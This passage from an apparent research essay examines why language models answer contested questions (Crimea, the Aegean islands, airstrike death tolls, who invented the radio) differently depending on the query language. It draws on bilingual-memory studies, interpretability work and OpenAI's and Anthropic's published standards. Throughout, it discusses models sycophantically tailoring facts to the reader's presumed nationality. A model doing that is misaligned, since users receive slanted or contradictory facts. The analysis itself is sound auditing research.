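| In English, without a persona | 34.1 | 52.0 |
| In English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3 | 53.4 |
| In the other language | 28.8 | 57.6 |

The persona reproduced about a third of the fall in confrontation and a quarter of the rise in redirection. The main differences remained when Won and Hu reworded the persona and when they kept only the questions with the most faithful translations. Languages with relatively high rates of confrontation under one prompt tended to have them under the other, so the persona captured some of the same pattern, but most of the effect of language apparently came from something else. This is weak evidence against the audience explanation, because answering as a native speaker is again imitation, and the model might respond differently to a native speaker who asked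 for advice.

The other recent study makes language and nationality easier to separate. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how acceptable people in a named society find behaviour such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. They compared the models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies.

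The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. For 16 societies, the researchers also asked in the local language, which modestly raised the average correlation with the survey's differences between societies, by 0.04 to 0.12. The prompt named the society in both versions, so the models didn't need the language to identify it. More likely, the local language helped them retrieve more information about that society.

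That explanation does not hold in every case. When Eriksson and colleagues paired each of four societies with each of four languages, the extra differences between societies matched the survey better in two models but not in the other two. None of the four models reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. Both countries speak Arabic, so a model that relies on language to recall local norms cannot use it to tell them apart.

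Neither study concerns contested political facts. Governments have no official position on whether to confront a boyfriend, and a wrong estimate of how Algerians feel about newspapers would offend few people. A model's answer might depend more on who is asking when the question is about Crimea.

### The experiment that would decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would ask a contested question, vary the query language and the user's stated nationality independently, and require every answer in the same language. None of the studies above does all of this.

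A researcher could ask in both Greek and Turkish which country is right about the Aegean islands, and instruct the model to answer in English. In some versions, the user would mention being Greek or Turkish. The user would sometimes also state an opinion that goes against their own country's position, so that the researcher could separate sycophancy from other kinds of adaptation.

The percentages below are invented. Each column shows how often a model would side with Turkey if that column's explanation were the only true one. The audience column describes a model that adapts to the user's nationality but ignores their opinion.

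| Query language | What the user mentions | Corpus (%) | Audience (%) | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Turkish | Nothing | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Greek | Being Turkish | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Turkish | Being Greek | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Greek | Being Turkish and agreeing with Greece | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Turkish | Being Greek and agreeing with Turkey | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The top two rows show the usual experiment, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ only when the language suggests one answer and the user's nationality or opinion suggests another. The percentages predicted by the corpus explanation follow the language in every row. The audience explanation's predictions follow the user's nationality, and the sycophancy explanation's follow the user's opinion wherever the user gives one.

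Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the gap between Turkish and Greek questions is 40 points when the user mentions nothing, and 30 points when the user's nationality is stated and is the same in both languages. Then

share of the effect due to a guess about nationality = 1 − 30/40 = 25 per cent.

A stated nationality can change the answers without explaining the effect of the query language. In another invented result, Turkish users get answers 10 points more favourable to Turkey than Greek users do, but the gap between the two query languages stays at 40 points. The model adapts to its readers in that case, but the query language must affect the answers in some other way. The results of Haslett and colleagues look more like this, although their study used personas rather than descriptions of the user.

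The calculation assumes that the model believes what users say about themselves. Someone who writes in Turkish and claims to be Greek is unusual, and the model might still treat them as partly Turkish. Adding a user from an unrelated country, such as a Canadian learning Turkish, would help.

The experiment also needs many answers. With 100 per version, the standard error of each gap would be about 6.5 points, and a fall in the gap from 40 to 30 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 per version, that fall would be more than three times its standard error. The answers should come from many different wordings of the question, because repeating one wording 1,000 times would give a precise result for that wording only.

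If the model must answer in English, it can't name a country simply because that name is a likely next word in a Turkish sentence. A second run with answers in the query language would show how much this affects the results. If the gap between languages remains when the prompt states the user's nationality, the cause could still be the training corpus, recall failure or translation. To separate these, researchers would have to change the training text and keep the questions fixed, as in the experiment that retrained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news.

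## Bilingual memory and model memory compared

In their study of disputed territories, Li and colleagues write that a model may name different owners of the Spratly Islands when asked in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, whereas a multilingual human "would likely answer consistently". The claim about humans is an assumption, since the study compares models only with one another. If it is right, research on bilinguals has little bearing on why models are inconsistent.

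Survey experiments give some reason to doubt that bilingual people answer the same way in both languages. Kenyans who took a political quiz in English did better than those who took it in Swahili, and Latinos surveyed in Spanish supported COVID-19 rules less than those surveyed in English. But because these experiments compared different groups of people, they don't show anyone contradicting themselves, and none included a question about who owns a territory. Memory research comes closer to testing whether a person's answers change with language, because the same person usually answers in both.

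### Remembering in the language of the event

Language-dependent memory is the tendency to recall a memory more easily in the language it was formed in. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a co-author who grew up in Moldova and easily recalls a childhood phone number in Romanian but struggles to give the digits in English.

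The usual explanation is the encoding specificity principle, which dates from the 1970s. People store some of the context along with an event, and being in a similar context later helps them retrieve it. In a well-known experiment, scuba divers who had learned lists of words underwater remembered them better underwater. On this view, language is also part of the context.

*Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999) tested this on 20 students at Cornell University who spoke Russian and English and had moved to the United States at an average age of 14. Each student had one interview in Russian and one in English. In each, the interviewer read out eight words, such as "birthday" or "doctor", and the student told the first story from their life that came to mind. The students believed the study was about storytelling. Afterwards, they reported which language people around them had been speaking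 during each event.

| Language spoken at the time of the event | Average number of memories, Russian interview | Average number of memories, English interview |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| English | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| A mixture | 1.45 | 1.75 |

Events from Russian-speaking times made up about 65 per cent of the memories in the Russian interview and 36 per cent in the English one. The memories in the Russian interview also came from an earlier age, 13.1 years on average compared with 16.1. Telling a story in Russian might have made students more likely to report that the event had happened in Russian, but that would not explain the difference in age.

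The interviewer spoke the language too, so students may have picked stories to suit a Russian-speaking or English-speaking listener. In a second experiment, with 24 students, the interviewer spoke one language throughout but read out half of the prompt words in the other. Students recalled more events from English-speaking times when the interview was in English (2.7 compared with 1.1), and also when the prompt word was in English (2.3 compared with 1.5). The listener and the language of the reply didn't change with the prompt word, so a wish to suit the listener can hardly explain the prompt word's effect. Marian and Neisser (2000), in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, conclude that language affects recall the way other kinds of context do.

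The interview language had a larger effect than the prompt words, and the difference was significant for the English memories. If models behave similarly, researchers who translate only part of a prompt, as Filip and colleagues did, will underestimate the effect of language.

Not every study finds the effect. Marian describes one in which the events elderly Spanish–English bilinguals recalled in their first language were no earlier than those they recalled in their second. They had used both languages for almost 40 years since immigrating, so the date of an event did not reliably indicate which language they had been using at the time.

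### Facts with one answer and facts with several

A model has no life events to remember, so bilinguals' general knowledge is a better comparison than their memories of their own lives. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also review experiments on general knowledge. In one, Mandarin–English bilinguals were asked to name a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance. The Statue of Liberty and a statue of Mao are both correct answers. People retrieved answers faster and more accurately in the language they had learned them in. This effect was more likely for questions with several correct answers, such as naming four lakes, than for questions with only one, such as naming the capital of Illinois.

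"Who invented the radio?" is more like the question about the statue. A Russian–English bilingual might well think of Popov first in Russian and Marconi first in English. Manev found a similar pattern in models, whose answers varied more between languages for people's occupations than for capital cities.

The claim that people answer consistently across languages is more plausible for territorial disputes. The question names both claimants, so nobody has to recall them, and a person who cares about Crimea usually has an opinion that they would defend in either language. But this consistency comes from having taken a side, so it doesn't show that people store facts independently of language. This is still a guess, because nobody seems to have asked bilingual people such questions in both languages.

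*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) claims that bilinguals recall information better in the language in which they learned it. They can usually still produce a fact in their other language if they speak it well, whereas models often can't, according to the paper.

### Shared concepts inside a model

To see why, researchers look at a model's internal state, the numbers it computes at each layer. They train a second network to break this state down into features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as smallness or French text.

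When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured where in a model this sharing happens. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. For each feature they calculated

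H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ,

where pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. They rescaled H to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. These models evidently start with the words of a particular language, work partly with concepts shared across languages, and then return to a particular language to write the answer. The pattern also appeared in a model trained without English, so it doesn't depend on English as a hidden common language. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute another by changing a few features in the final layers.

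These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the sharing between languages is far from complete. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, swapped the values of shared features between languages while models solved mathematical problems. How much the languages shared, and at which layers, depended strongly on the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that some features that respond to toxic language were common to several languages, mostly in the middle layers, but the overlap varied from one pair of languages to another. Toxicity depends on social judgement, so this result may be a better guide to political concepts than the results on smallness or arithmetic.

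### Facts that a model has but does not produce

If the middle layers share concepts, a fact learned in English should be available in Japanese. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why it often isn't. They tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 2,862 facts in English and five other languages, and converted its internal state into words at each layer. When the model answered correctly in another language, the English answer usually appeared first, around layer 21, and the model then translated it into the query language.

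The model answered 21.3 per cent of the questions correctly. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the right English answer appeared inside the model but never became the right answer in the query language. In the other 78.3 per cent, the right English answer did not appear.

Lu and colleagues could partly repair the faulty conversion. The model was much better at translating the answers when simply told to translate them, with 56.1 per cent correct. They therefore calculated

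Δ = (average internal state when translating) − (average internal state when recalling facts)

and added Δ to the state at layer 21 while the model answered a factual question. When the model had found the right English answer, it now converted it correctly 67.7 per cent of the time, up from 39.6 per cent. Together with a similar correction for the earlier stage, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. As in the experiment by Diskind and colleagues, the model had evidently stored many of the missing facts already.

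Wang and colleagues, who found the error about Canada's capital, say that models fail mainly at the switch into the query language. The figures for Llama 3.2 suggest that failures before that switch can be more common, at least in a small model. *PolyFact* (2026) draws on both studies and describes how a model can fail to use knowledge it has, either by not connecting the question to the shared concepts or by not turning the answer into the right words.

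Some facts are also rare in the training text. Liu and colleagues studied OLMo, a model whose developers published its training text. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both parts of each fact, such as France and Paris. The chance that OLMo recalled a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (a correlation of 0.93). OLMo also recalled some facts that were rare in a given language, mainly because they were common in English, but this transfer was limited and largely confined to facts about names.

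These studies concern undisputed facts. They make it plausible that "Popov" comes up more readily in Russian because Russian texts pair the name with radio more often. They don't show that the same pattern explains why a model changes its answer about Crimea, which is often written about in every major language.

### Moving political positions from the inside

A political leaning might be stored differently because it is not a fact to retrieve. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) first gave the Political Compass questionnaire to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages. However, they used only one version of each statement per language, so the official translations could have caused some of the differences.

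The larger models produced more statistically significant differences between languages. In Aya Expanse, a family of multilingual models, 28 of 91 language pairs differed on the social axis in the small model and 53 did in the large one. Yet the large model's answers in different languages were also closer together on the compass. Both can be true if its answers vary less with wording, because a test can then detect smaller gaps. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that larger models share more between languages.

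Gurgurov and colleagues then changed the internal state of Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters. They recorded its activity on liberal and conservative texts in English and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages for the two kinds of text, and the division gives v a length of 1. The researchers computed v separately for many small components of the model and added a multiple of it to the 256 that best distinguished the two kinds of text. The model's English answers moved in the chosen direction under all 11 wordings. Its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French moved too, although the texts were all in English.

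Part of what the model uses to answer political questions is therefore shared across several languages. But the intervention was crude. At one setting, the average number of unusable Turkish answers on a 62-statement questionnaire rose from 0.6 to 32.8, so the shifted Turkish score is based on far fewer answers.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) seems to point the other way. It calculates a political direction separately in each language and describes the results as disconnected until a further step aligns each language's internal states with those for English. The two findings are compatible if the directions overlap only partly. When two directions differ by an angle θ, a push of strength α along one of them moves the state by

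α × cos θ

along the other. At an angle of 60 degrees, half of the push carries over. An English direction could then shift Turkish answers without being the Turkish direction.

Changing the answers in this way doesn't show that the query language changes them through the same mechanism. A researcher could test whether it does by translating a question into Turkish, measuring how far the internal state shifts along the political direction, and checking whether the size of the shift predicts the change in the answer.

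### Which likenesses hold

Each of the three main processes from survey research has a possible counterpart in models.

| Process in people | Possible counterpart in models | What is alike |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Retrieval that depends on the query language | The outcome, and the cause in a broad sense |
| Accommodation | A guess about the audience | At most the outcome |
| Differential item functioning | Wording that works differently in two languages | The method for detecting it |

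The case for accessibility is the strongest. In both people and models, whatever was learned together with a language is easier to retrieve in that language, and more exposure makes it easier still. The causal evidence is better for models, because researchers can change what a model learns but cannot assign people to different upbringings. Waight and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on different Chinese texts, and its answers changed.

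People and models also seem to behave alike when they know one language much better than another. According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, people who are weak in a language lose more by being tested in it than they gain from having learned the material in it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models often answered questions about a country such as China better in English than in the country's own language.

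The two kinds of memory are less alike in their details. In the theory of encoding specificity, a person stores an event together with its surroundings, whereas a model stores no events and its training adjusts the same set of numbers for every text. People fluent in both languages also seldom have trouble converting a familiar name from one to the other, but such conversions accounted for about a fifth of Llama 3.2's errors.

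Accommodation is a weaker match because it doesn't involve a guess about the person asking. It is more like a model continuing a Russian text as a Russian author would than a model adapting to a Russian reader. Social desirability is a closer human counterpart to guessing about the audience.

Similar outcomes are also poor evidence of a shared cause, because even in people the same outcome can have several possible causes. In *Mother Tongue or Non-Native Language?*, Heinritz (2025) analysed a survey of refugees in Germany. Syrians who responded in their mother tongue gave answers about gender roles and religion closer to the norms associated with that language. Heinritz attributes this to language-dependent memory, arguing that people learn most social norms in their mother tongue. Accommodation could also explain the result, and so could self-selection, since the survey did not assign languages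 at random.

Differential item functioning is a fault in the question, so the comparison doesn't require people and models to think alike. The mistranslated Russian question about which side "came forward" in the war in Ukraine would be faulty whether a person or a model answered it.

### Where the comparison fails

The Cornell students had learned Russian in one country and most of their English in another, so each language was tied to a period of their lives, a place and a set of people. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, including both sides of most disputes, and has no personal past tied to any language. When its answers favor Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian, it is switching sides with the language, which few people from either country would do.

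People also have reasons to keep their answers consistent. They belong to groups, remember what they said before and can notice a mistake. Marian describes a woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade and, when asked in her native language for her apartment number, gave the number of her old flat in her native country. She corrected herself at once. Llama 2 did not correct its answer about Toronto, and a model can't compare answers it gives in separate conversations. Newer models that reason before answering can do some checking, which may be why telling them to consider where a fact comes from improves their recall.

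The tendency to please also has different origins in people and models. A respondent in Kenya may worry about what a particular official will think or do. A model has no such worry, and any tendency it has to please comes from post-training, in which developers reward answers that people have rated highly. Those ratings come from many people, mostly in English, so the model may learn a general habit of agreeing without learning what Turkish or Greek readers want to hear about the Aegean.

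For these reasons, the results from bilingual people can't settle which explanation is right for models. But they show that language can affect recall without any attempt to please the listener, as it did when only the prompt word changed. So an answer that favours the speakers of the query language is not in itself a sign of sycophancy.

### What auditors can borrow

The methods of survey research apply to language models better than its theories do. Random assignment matters most when an auditor uses real conversations. People who choose different survey languages also differ in other ways, although Peytcheva (2020), in *The effect of language of survey administration on the response formation process*, warns against attributing every difference in their answers to those other differences. Similarly, a company that compares its chatbot's Russian and English conversations is comparing different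 users with different questions. It should take a random sample of the questions and put each one to the model in both languages. In a designed test, the auditor can randomly assign wordings, translations and the order of the answer options, so that none of them always goes with the same language.

Several independent translations would reduce the influence of any one translator. If translators' choices typically shift the result by s, the average of k independent translations is typically off by only

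s / √k,

so four translations halve the error. Two translation programs may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar texts, so at least some of the translations should come from people.

Tests of invariance, which check whether a question measures the same thing in both languages, are harder to adapt to models because they compare how people with different attitudes answer each question. A model is only one respondent, however many times an auditor asks it, and its repeated answers differ mainly by chance. The auditor needs respondents whose attitudes differ, such as many models, or one model pushed by varying amounts along a political direction, as in the work of Gurgurov and colleagues.

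Suppose each extra push moves most answers by 0.5 points in English and 0.4 in Turkish, but moves one answer by 0.5 in English and not at all in Turkish. The smaller shift in most Turkish answers could mean that the push is weaker in Turkish. The question whose answer didn't move in Turkish probably doesn't measure the same attitude in both languages, so the auditor should check its translation. This comparison would work only if the pushes were small enough that the model still answered nearly every question.

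Auditors should also report a model's position in each language separately. Zhang (2018), in *Political Implications of Bilingual Cognition*, suggests that multilingual people's opinions might be better thought of as vectors (lists of values) than as scalars (single values). A model that scores +5 in Greek and −5 in Turkish on the Aegean dispute has the same average as one that scores 0 in both, but only the first gives its Greek and Turkish users opposite answers.

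## Whether the inconsistency is an alignment failure

When a language model gives a Turkish speaker Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, the cause may be one-sided training text, faulty recall, or a tendency to give answers users will like. Whether this is an alignment failure depends partly on the cause and partly on what "alignment" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three tests

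Alignment failure can be defined in three ways. Under the intent test, a model fails if it behaves in a way its developer didn't want. A judge usually has to infer the developer's intent from published standards. Under the user test, a model fails if it misleads the people who use it, whatever the developer wanted. Under the training test, a model fails if training rewarded the wrong thing, such as agreement instead of accuracy, and the model learned to produce it.

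The same answer can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a government that holds no free elections builds a chatbot to call its country a democracy in every language. The chatbot does what its developer intended, and training rewarded that behaviour, but it still misleads its users. OpenAI, by contrast, presumably didn't want GPT-3.5 to deny real airstrikes, and the denials would have misled anyone who believed them. But if the model failed to recall the airstrikes, training may have rewarded nothing except predicting text.

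Predicting text is a questionable goal because it rewards a model for reproducing whatever people write, including false claims. If that counts as rewarding the wrong thing, every mistake a model learns from its training text is an alignment failure, and the training test no longer separates one cause from another. The test is more useful if it is limited to post-training, where the developer decides which answers to reward. A researcher would then need evidence that raters or automatic graders preferred answers that suited the reader's country to show a failure. None of the experiments on query language examined those ratings.

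### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Objectivity is a default that users can override by asking the model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, to take a particular perspective. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), GPT should not infer that preference "merely from what it thinks they want to hear". GPT would break this fairly specific rule if it took Turkey's side because it guessed that a Turkish speaker would like that. If it took that side because most of its Turkish training text does, it would not have made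 that guess, but it would still have failed to approach the question objectively.

OpenAI also added guidance on using context, such as past conversations and memories, to understand what people want. In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. If the model remembers that the user supports San Francisco, it may answer for that team, but it shouldn't guess without any context. This suggests that a model may use context, including the query language, to work out which question the user is asking, as it would for a question about a football's colour or "your country's" dialling code. A Greek and a Turk who ask who owns an island are asking the same question, so the guidance doesn't permit the different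 answers that the rule on objectivity forbids.

The 2025 version is still a reasonable guide to the details, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the later version in philosophy and practice. In both, each rule has a level of authority. Users can override the 2025 rules on objectivity, lying and sycophancy only by an explicit instruction, whereas a contextual cue is enough to override guidelines, the weakest rules. Writing in Turkish is at most a contextual cue, so it shouldn't override the objectivity rule.

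For ChatGPT, OpenAI also promised in 2025 that localisation would never override any rule ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law. The promise was in the section on red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. But it did not cover guidelines, which included expressing uncertainty and treating no topic as off limits. A version of ChatGPT for one country could therefore hedge less about a disputed border, or avoid the subject, without breaking the promise. However, another part of the 2025 Spec counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users.

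OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that when a question has an objective answer, rewording it should not change the facts the model gives. The rule is about sycophancy and doesn't mention translation, but it would be odd to forbid factual differences between two English wordings and allow them between English and Russian.

OpenAI is less clear about disputes. It wanted the model to give each view attention in proportion to the evidence for it and how widely people accept it. The evidence for Popov is the same everywhere, but acceptance is much higher in Russia, and OpenAI didn't specify whose acceptance counts. If acceptance in the reader's country counts, a Russian answer should give Popov more space than an Italian one, but if worldwide acceptance counts, the two answers should be the same.

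OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Its alignment blog reports compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for later GPT-5 models. An overall score like that could hide a gap between languages. For example, a hypothetical model follows the rules in 88 per cent of tests in English and 70 per cent in other languages. If nine tests in ten are in English, its overall score is 86.2 per cent, only 1.8 points below its English score.

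### Anthropic and Claude's manner

Anthropic relies less on rules and asks for "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually" in its constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic's July 2026 study *Claude's values across models and languages*, the constitution covers values such as honesty, warmth and caution but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages.

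For the study, Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. The sample covered three models and the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude marked which of 339 values appeared in each conversation, and the researchers condensed these into four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

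Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. They were most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. In Dutch, Claude was more open about its own errors.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The four scales capture only about 15 per cent of the variation left after the adjustments. The Decoder also points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the family under study, assigned the labels. If it reads ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, part of the measured difference comes from the labelling. Anthropic checked for language bias but couldn't fully exclude it. People who write in Hindi may also differ from those who write in Russian in ways that the adjustments miss.

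Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. If the warmer answer leaves out a serious flaw, the answers differ in substance as well as tone. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026), however, treats the finding as a matter of tone and suggests that readers who want a friendlier chatbot switch languages.

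Anthropic did not deliberately choose these differences and is unsure how much of the variation is desirable. The intent test gives no clear result here, because a model can't depart from an intention its developer hasn't formed. The model may still fail the user test if the Hindi speaker invests in a bad plan.

### One set of facts or local answers

One argument for giving everyone the same facts is that users may not realize the answers depend on language. Someone who buys a Greek newspaper expects a Greek view of the Aegean and can allow for it, but someone who switches a chatbot from English to Greek probably thinks of it as the same product. People who read only one language also can't compare the answers. Language is also a poor guide to people's loyalties. Many Ukrainians speak Russian as their first language, so a model that supports Russia's claim to Crimea in Russian gives that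 answer to them too.

By this argument, the answers should agree on facts, but that leaves open which answer they should agree on. In practice the English one has an advantage, because English dominates the training text and most post-training. A developer who made the answers in every language match the English ones might only be spreading one group's view of the world and calling it neutral. GPT-3.5's English answers about China's problems, for instance, were unusually harsh.

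The main argument for local answers is that a good answer about inheritance, schooling or politeness has to fit the place where the reader lives. In one example, OpenAI asks the model to explain what a jirga, an Afghan council of elders, does, why people value it and what its critics object to. It treats an answer that dismisses jirgas and recommends modern courts as a violation. In an explanation of its approach, OpenAI also rejects training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A similar concern applies to settling every moral question the same way for all users.

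But the variation that models produce may not match the variation among people. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with large surveys of national populations. The judgements varied meaningfully between languages, but this variation did not preserve the moral diversity between countries. If that is typical, people who defend local answers can't cite the present differences as an example of what they want. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, so even a model whose Spanish answers perfectly matched the average opinion of Spanish speakers would misrepresent most of those countries.

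A model can respect local views without asserting them. It can explain in every language that Turkey claims an island, and give a Turkish reader more detail about the Turkish argument, without concluding that Turkey is right. The language of the query can reasonably affect which laws, examples and background the model includes, but letting it change whether the model says an airstrike happened is much harder to justify.

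### A fault of data rather than of aims

Others would object that most of this inconsistency is not an alignment failure. A model that gives a wrong death toll in Kurdish isn't trying to deceive Kurds, just as the Moldovan psychologist who struggles to recall a phone number in English isn't hiding it from English speakers. The 2025 Spec similarly listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks, and its examples of execution errors included sharing inaccurate information.

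The 2026 version groups failures of recall with answers changed to please the reader, and treats both as failures that originate with GPT. Mowshowitz would have kept them apart, with good reason, because they need different fixes. Better data or a web search can fix a failure of recall. Neither would stop a model that can recall the right answer but changes it to please the reader, and better recall might even help such a model select facts the reader will like.

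The distinction between an incapable model and a misaligned one is less sharp in practice. A model that has stored the right answer but doesn't produce it isn't clearly either. Training on one-sided text is also partly a choice. A company may not have known that its data included scripted news, but Waight and colleagues have since published a way to find it, so leaving it there is now a decision. The fault may have begun in the data, but a developer who measures it and does nothing has at least accepted it.

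### Omission, framing and contradiction

Two answers contradict each other if they can't both be true, as when one gives twenty deaths as the full count for an airstrike and the other gives sixty. An omission is something one answer leaves out and the other includes, such as Popov's name. Two answers differ in framing if they use different words or emphasis for the same facts, such as "reunification" and "annexation" for Crimea.

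Contradiction is the easiest of these to prove, but omission can be more harmful. A reader can look up a suspicious number but has no reason to search for a rival claim they have never heard of. OpenAI treats withholding information as lying if it is deliberate and would materially change what the user believes. A model that leaves Popov out because it didn't recall the name has not lied by that definition. But the reader still doesn't learn about him, so the answer may fail the user test.

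A model can often repair an omission by mentioning the dispute. "Spain governs Ceuta and Morocco claims it" is true and useful in Spanish, Arabic and English, and the order of the two facts matters much less than including both. But mentioning the dispute doesn't resolve a contradiction between the main answers in different languages. GPT-4 noted the dispute in both of its answers about Crimea, but each answer still favoured its own readers' side.

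Disclosure can also do harm when there is little real doubt. Romania did annul its election, and presenting this as one of two views would help anyone who wanted to deny it. The 2025 Spec warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI's advice on numbers is more useful for an uncertain death toll. It says the model should give a range or an approximate figure, and prefer no answer to a wrong one. A range of 20 to 60, with the source of each figure, is better than a precise 40 that nobody reported.

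Naming the source is especially important for state media. Waight and colleagues worry that a government's message loses its source when it passes through a language model. Readers can discount an official slogan in a party newspaper because they know who wrote it, but the same slogan in a chatbot's own voice looks like an independent judgement. It is accurate in any language to say that the Chinese government calls its system a "whole-process people's democracy", but saying that China is such a democracy presents the government's view as fact.

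Adding that attribution is hard if the model relies on memory. Much official wording reaches the training text through unrelated websites that don't identify its source, so a developer can't use that text to train the model to cite the source.

### The tests applied to four questions

The table applies the three tests to one example of each kind of contested question. The second and fourth examples come from experiments described earlier, and the other two are simplified. The intent column uses OpenAI's published standards, regardless of which company made the model.

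| Question and difference | Intent test | User test | Training test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed number: 20 deaths in Hebrew and 60 in Arabic, both without qualification | Fails, since facts should not vary and the doubt goes unmentioned | Fails for at least one group of readers | Not shown; a recall failure could produce both figures |
| Territory: Greece is right about the Aegean in Greek, Turkey in Turkish | Fails, unless the user asked for one side | Fails if readers take the answer as impartial | Unknown without a test that varies the reader and the language separately |
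| Credit: Marconi and Popov in Russian, only Marconi in English | Unclear, because it depends on whose acceptance counts | A mild failure for English readers, worse if the answer calls Marconi the sole inventor | Not shown; the Russian answer adds a rival and drops nobody |
| Evaluation: neutral text on immigration is closer to the case in favour in German than in Thai | Probably fails if the gap comes from the text and not from the measurement | Hard to judge, since no position is correct | Unknown |

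The answers about the death toll are the clearest failure in the table, but a motive to please is least needed to explain them. Raters' preferences could easily have shaped the answer about immigration, but there is no agreed standard for saying that either group of readers was misled. Someone who counts only the training test as a test of alignment would therefore worry about different questions from someone who cares mainly about users.

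A small change in the answer can change the verdict. If the model presented both claims to the Aegean islands without choosing between them, it would pass the intent test in both languages. However, OpenAI's 2025 Spec required the model to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, so a different answer to those questions in one language would fail the test.

### Remedies and their costs

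The easiest remedy is to have the model translate the question internally, recall the answer in a better-documented language and translate it back. Diskind and colleagues prompted models to do this, which helped the models produce facts they otherwise missed. But those facts were undisputed and each was associated with a single language. The Aegean dispute involves at least two, so a model would have to recall and compare the Greek and Turkish accounts, and nobody seems to have tested this.

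Always translating into English would be simpler, but it would let people who write in English decide every dispute. It can also lose local detail, as happened when chatbots used English sources to answer questions about Hindi news.

Searching for sources in several languages is the best-supported way to reduce the inconsistency on contested questions. When Li, Luo and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages in several languages, most of the territorial bias disappeared in two models, whereas passages in the query language alone made one model's answers less consistent. Multilingual search requires the system to run more searches and process more text. Its benefit also depends on which sources it finds. Wikipedia's editors argue over disputed articles, whereas an open web search can return state media.

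Consistency training would change the model itself. The developer puts the same question in two languages and penalises any difference between the answers, for example by minimising

loss = task error + λ × D(answer in language 1, answer in language 2),

where D measures the difference between the answers and λ sets how much it matters. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, political training in English carried over to related languages, so this kind of training could plausibly spread beyond the languages a developer uses. But there seems to be no published test of it on disputes like these.

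The main risk is that D is zero whenever the two answers match, even if both are wrong. In the earlier invented airstrike, 5 people died and the model's answers averaged 12 in Arabic and 8.5 in Hebrew. If training brings both averages to 10.25, the gap between the languages disappears, but the average error stays at 5.25 deaths because the Arabic answer moves closer to the truth by the same amount as the Hebrew one moves away from it. Only the task error can move the answers towards the truth, and the developer needs a reliable record to calculate it.

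The remaining remedy is to train or instruct the model to state the rival claims. This is best suited to disputed territories and inventions, because a developer can check whether an answer names every serious claimant without first deciding who is right. Models already state rival claims in most answers about disputed inventions, but rarely when they read conflicting documents. Instructions can also go wrong, as the peacekeeper prompt did on the Golan Heights.

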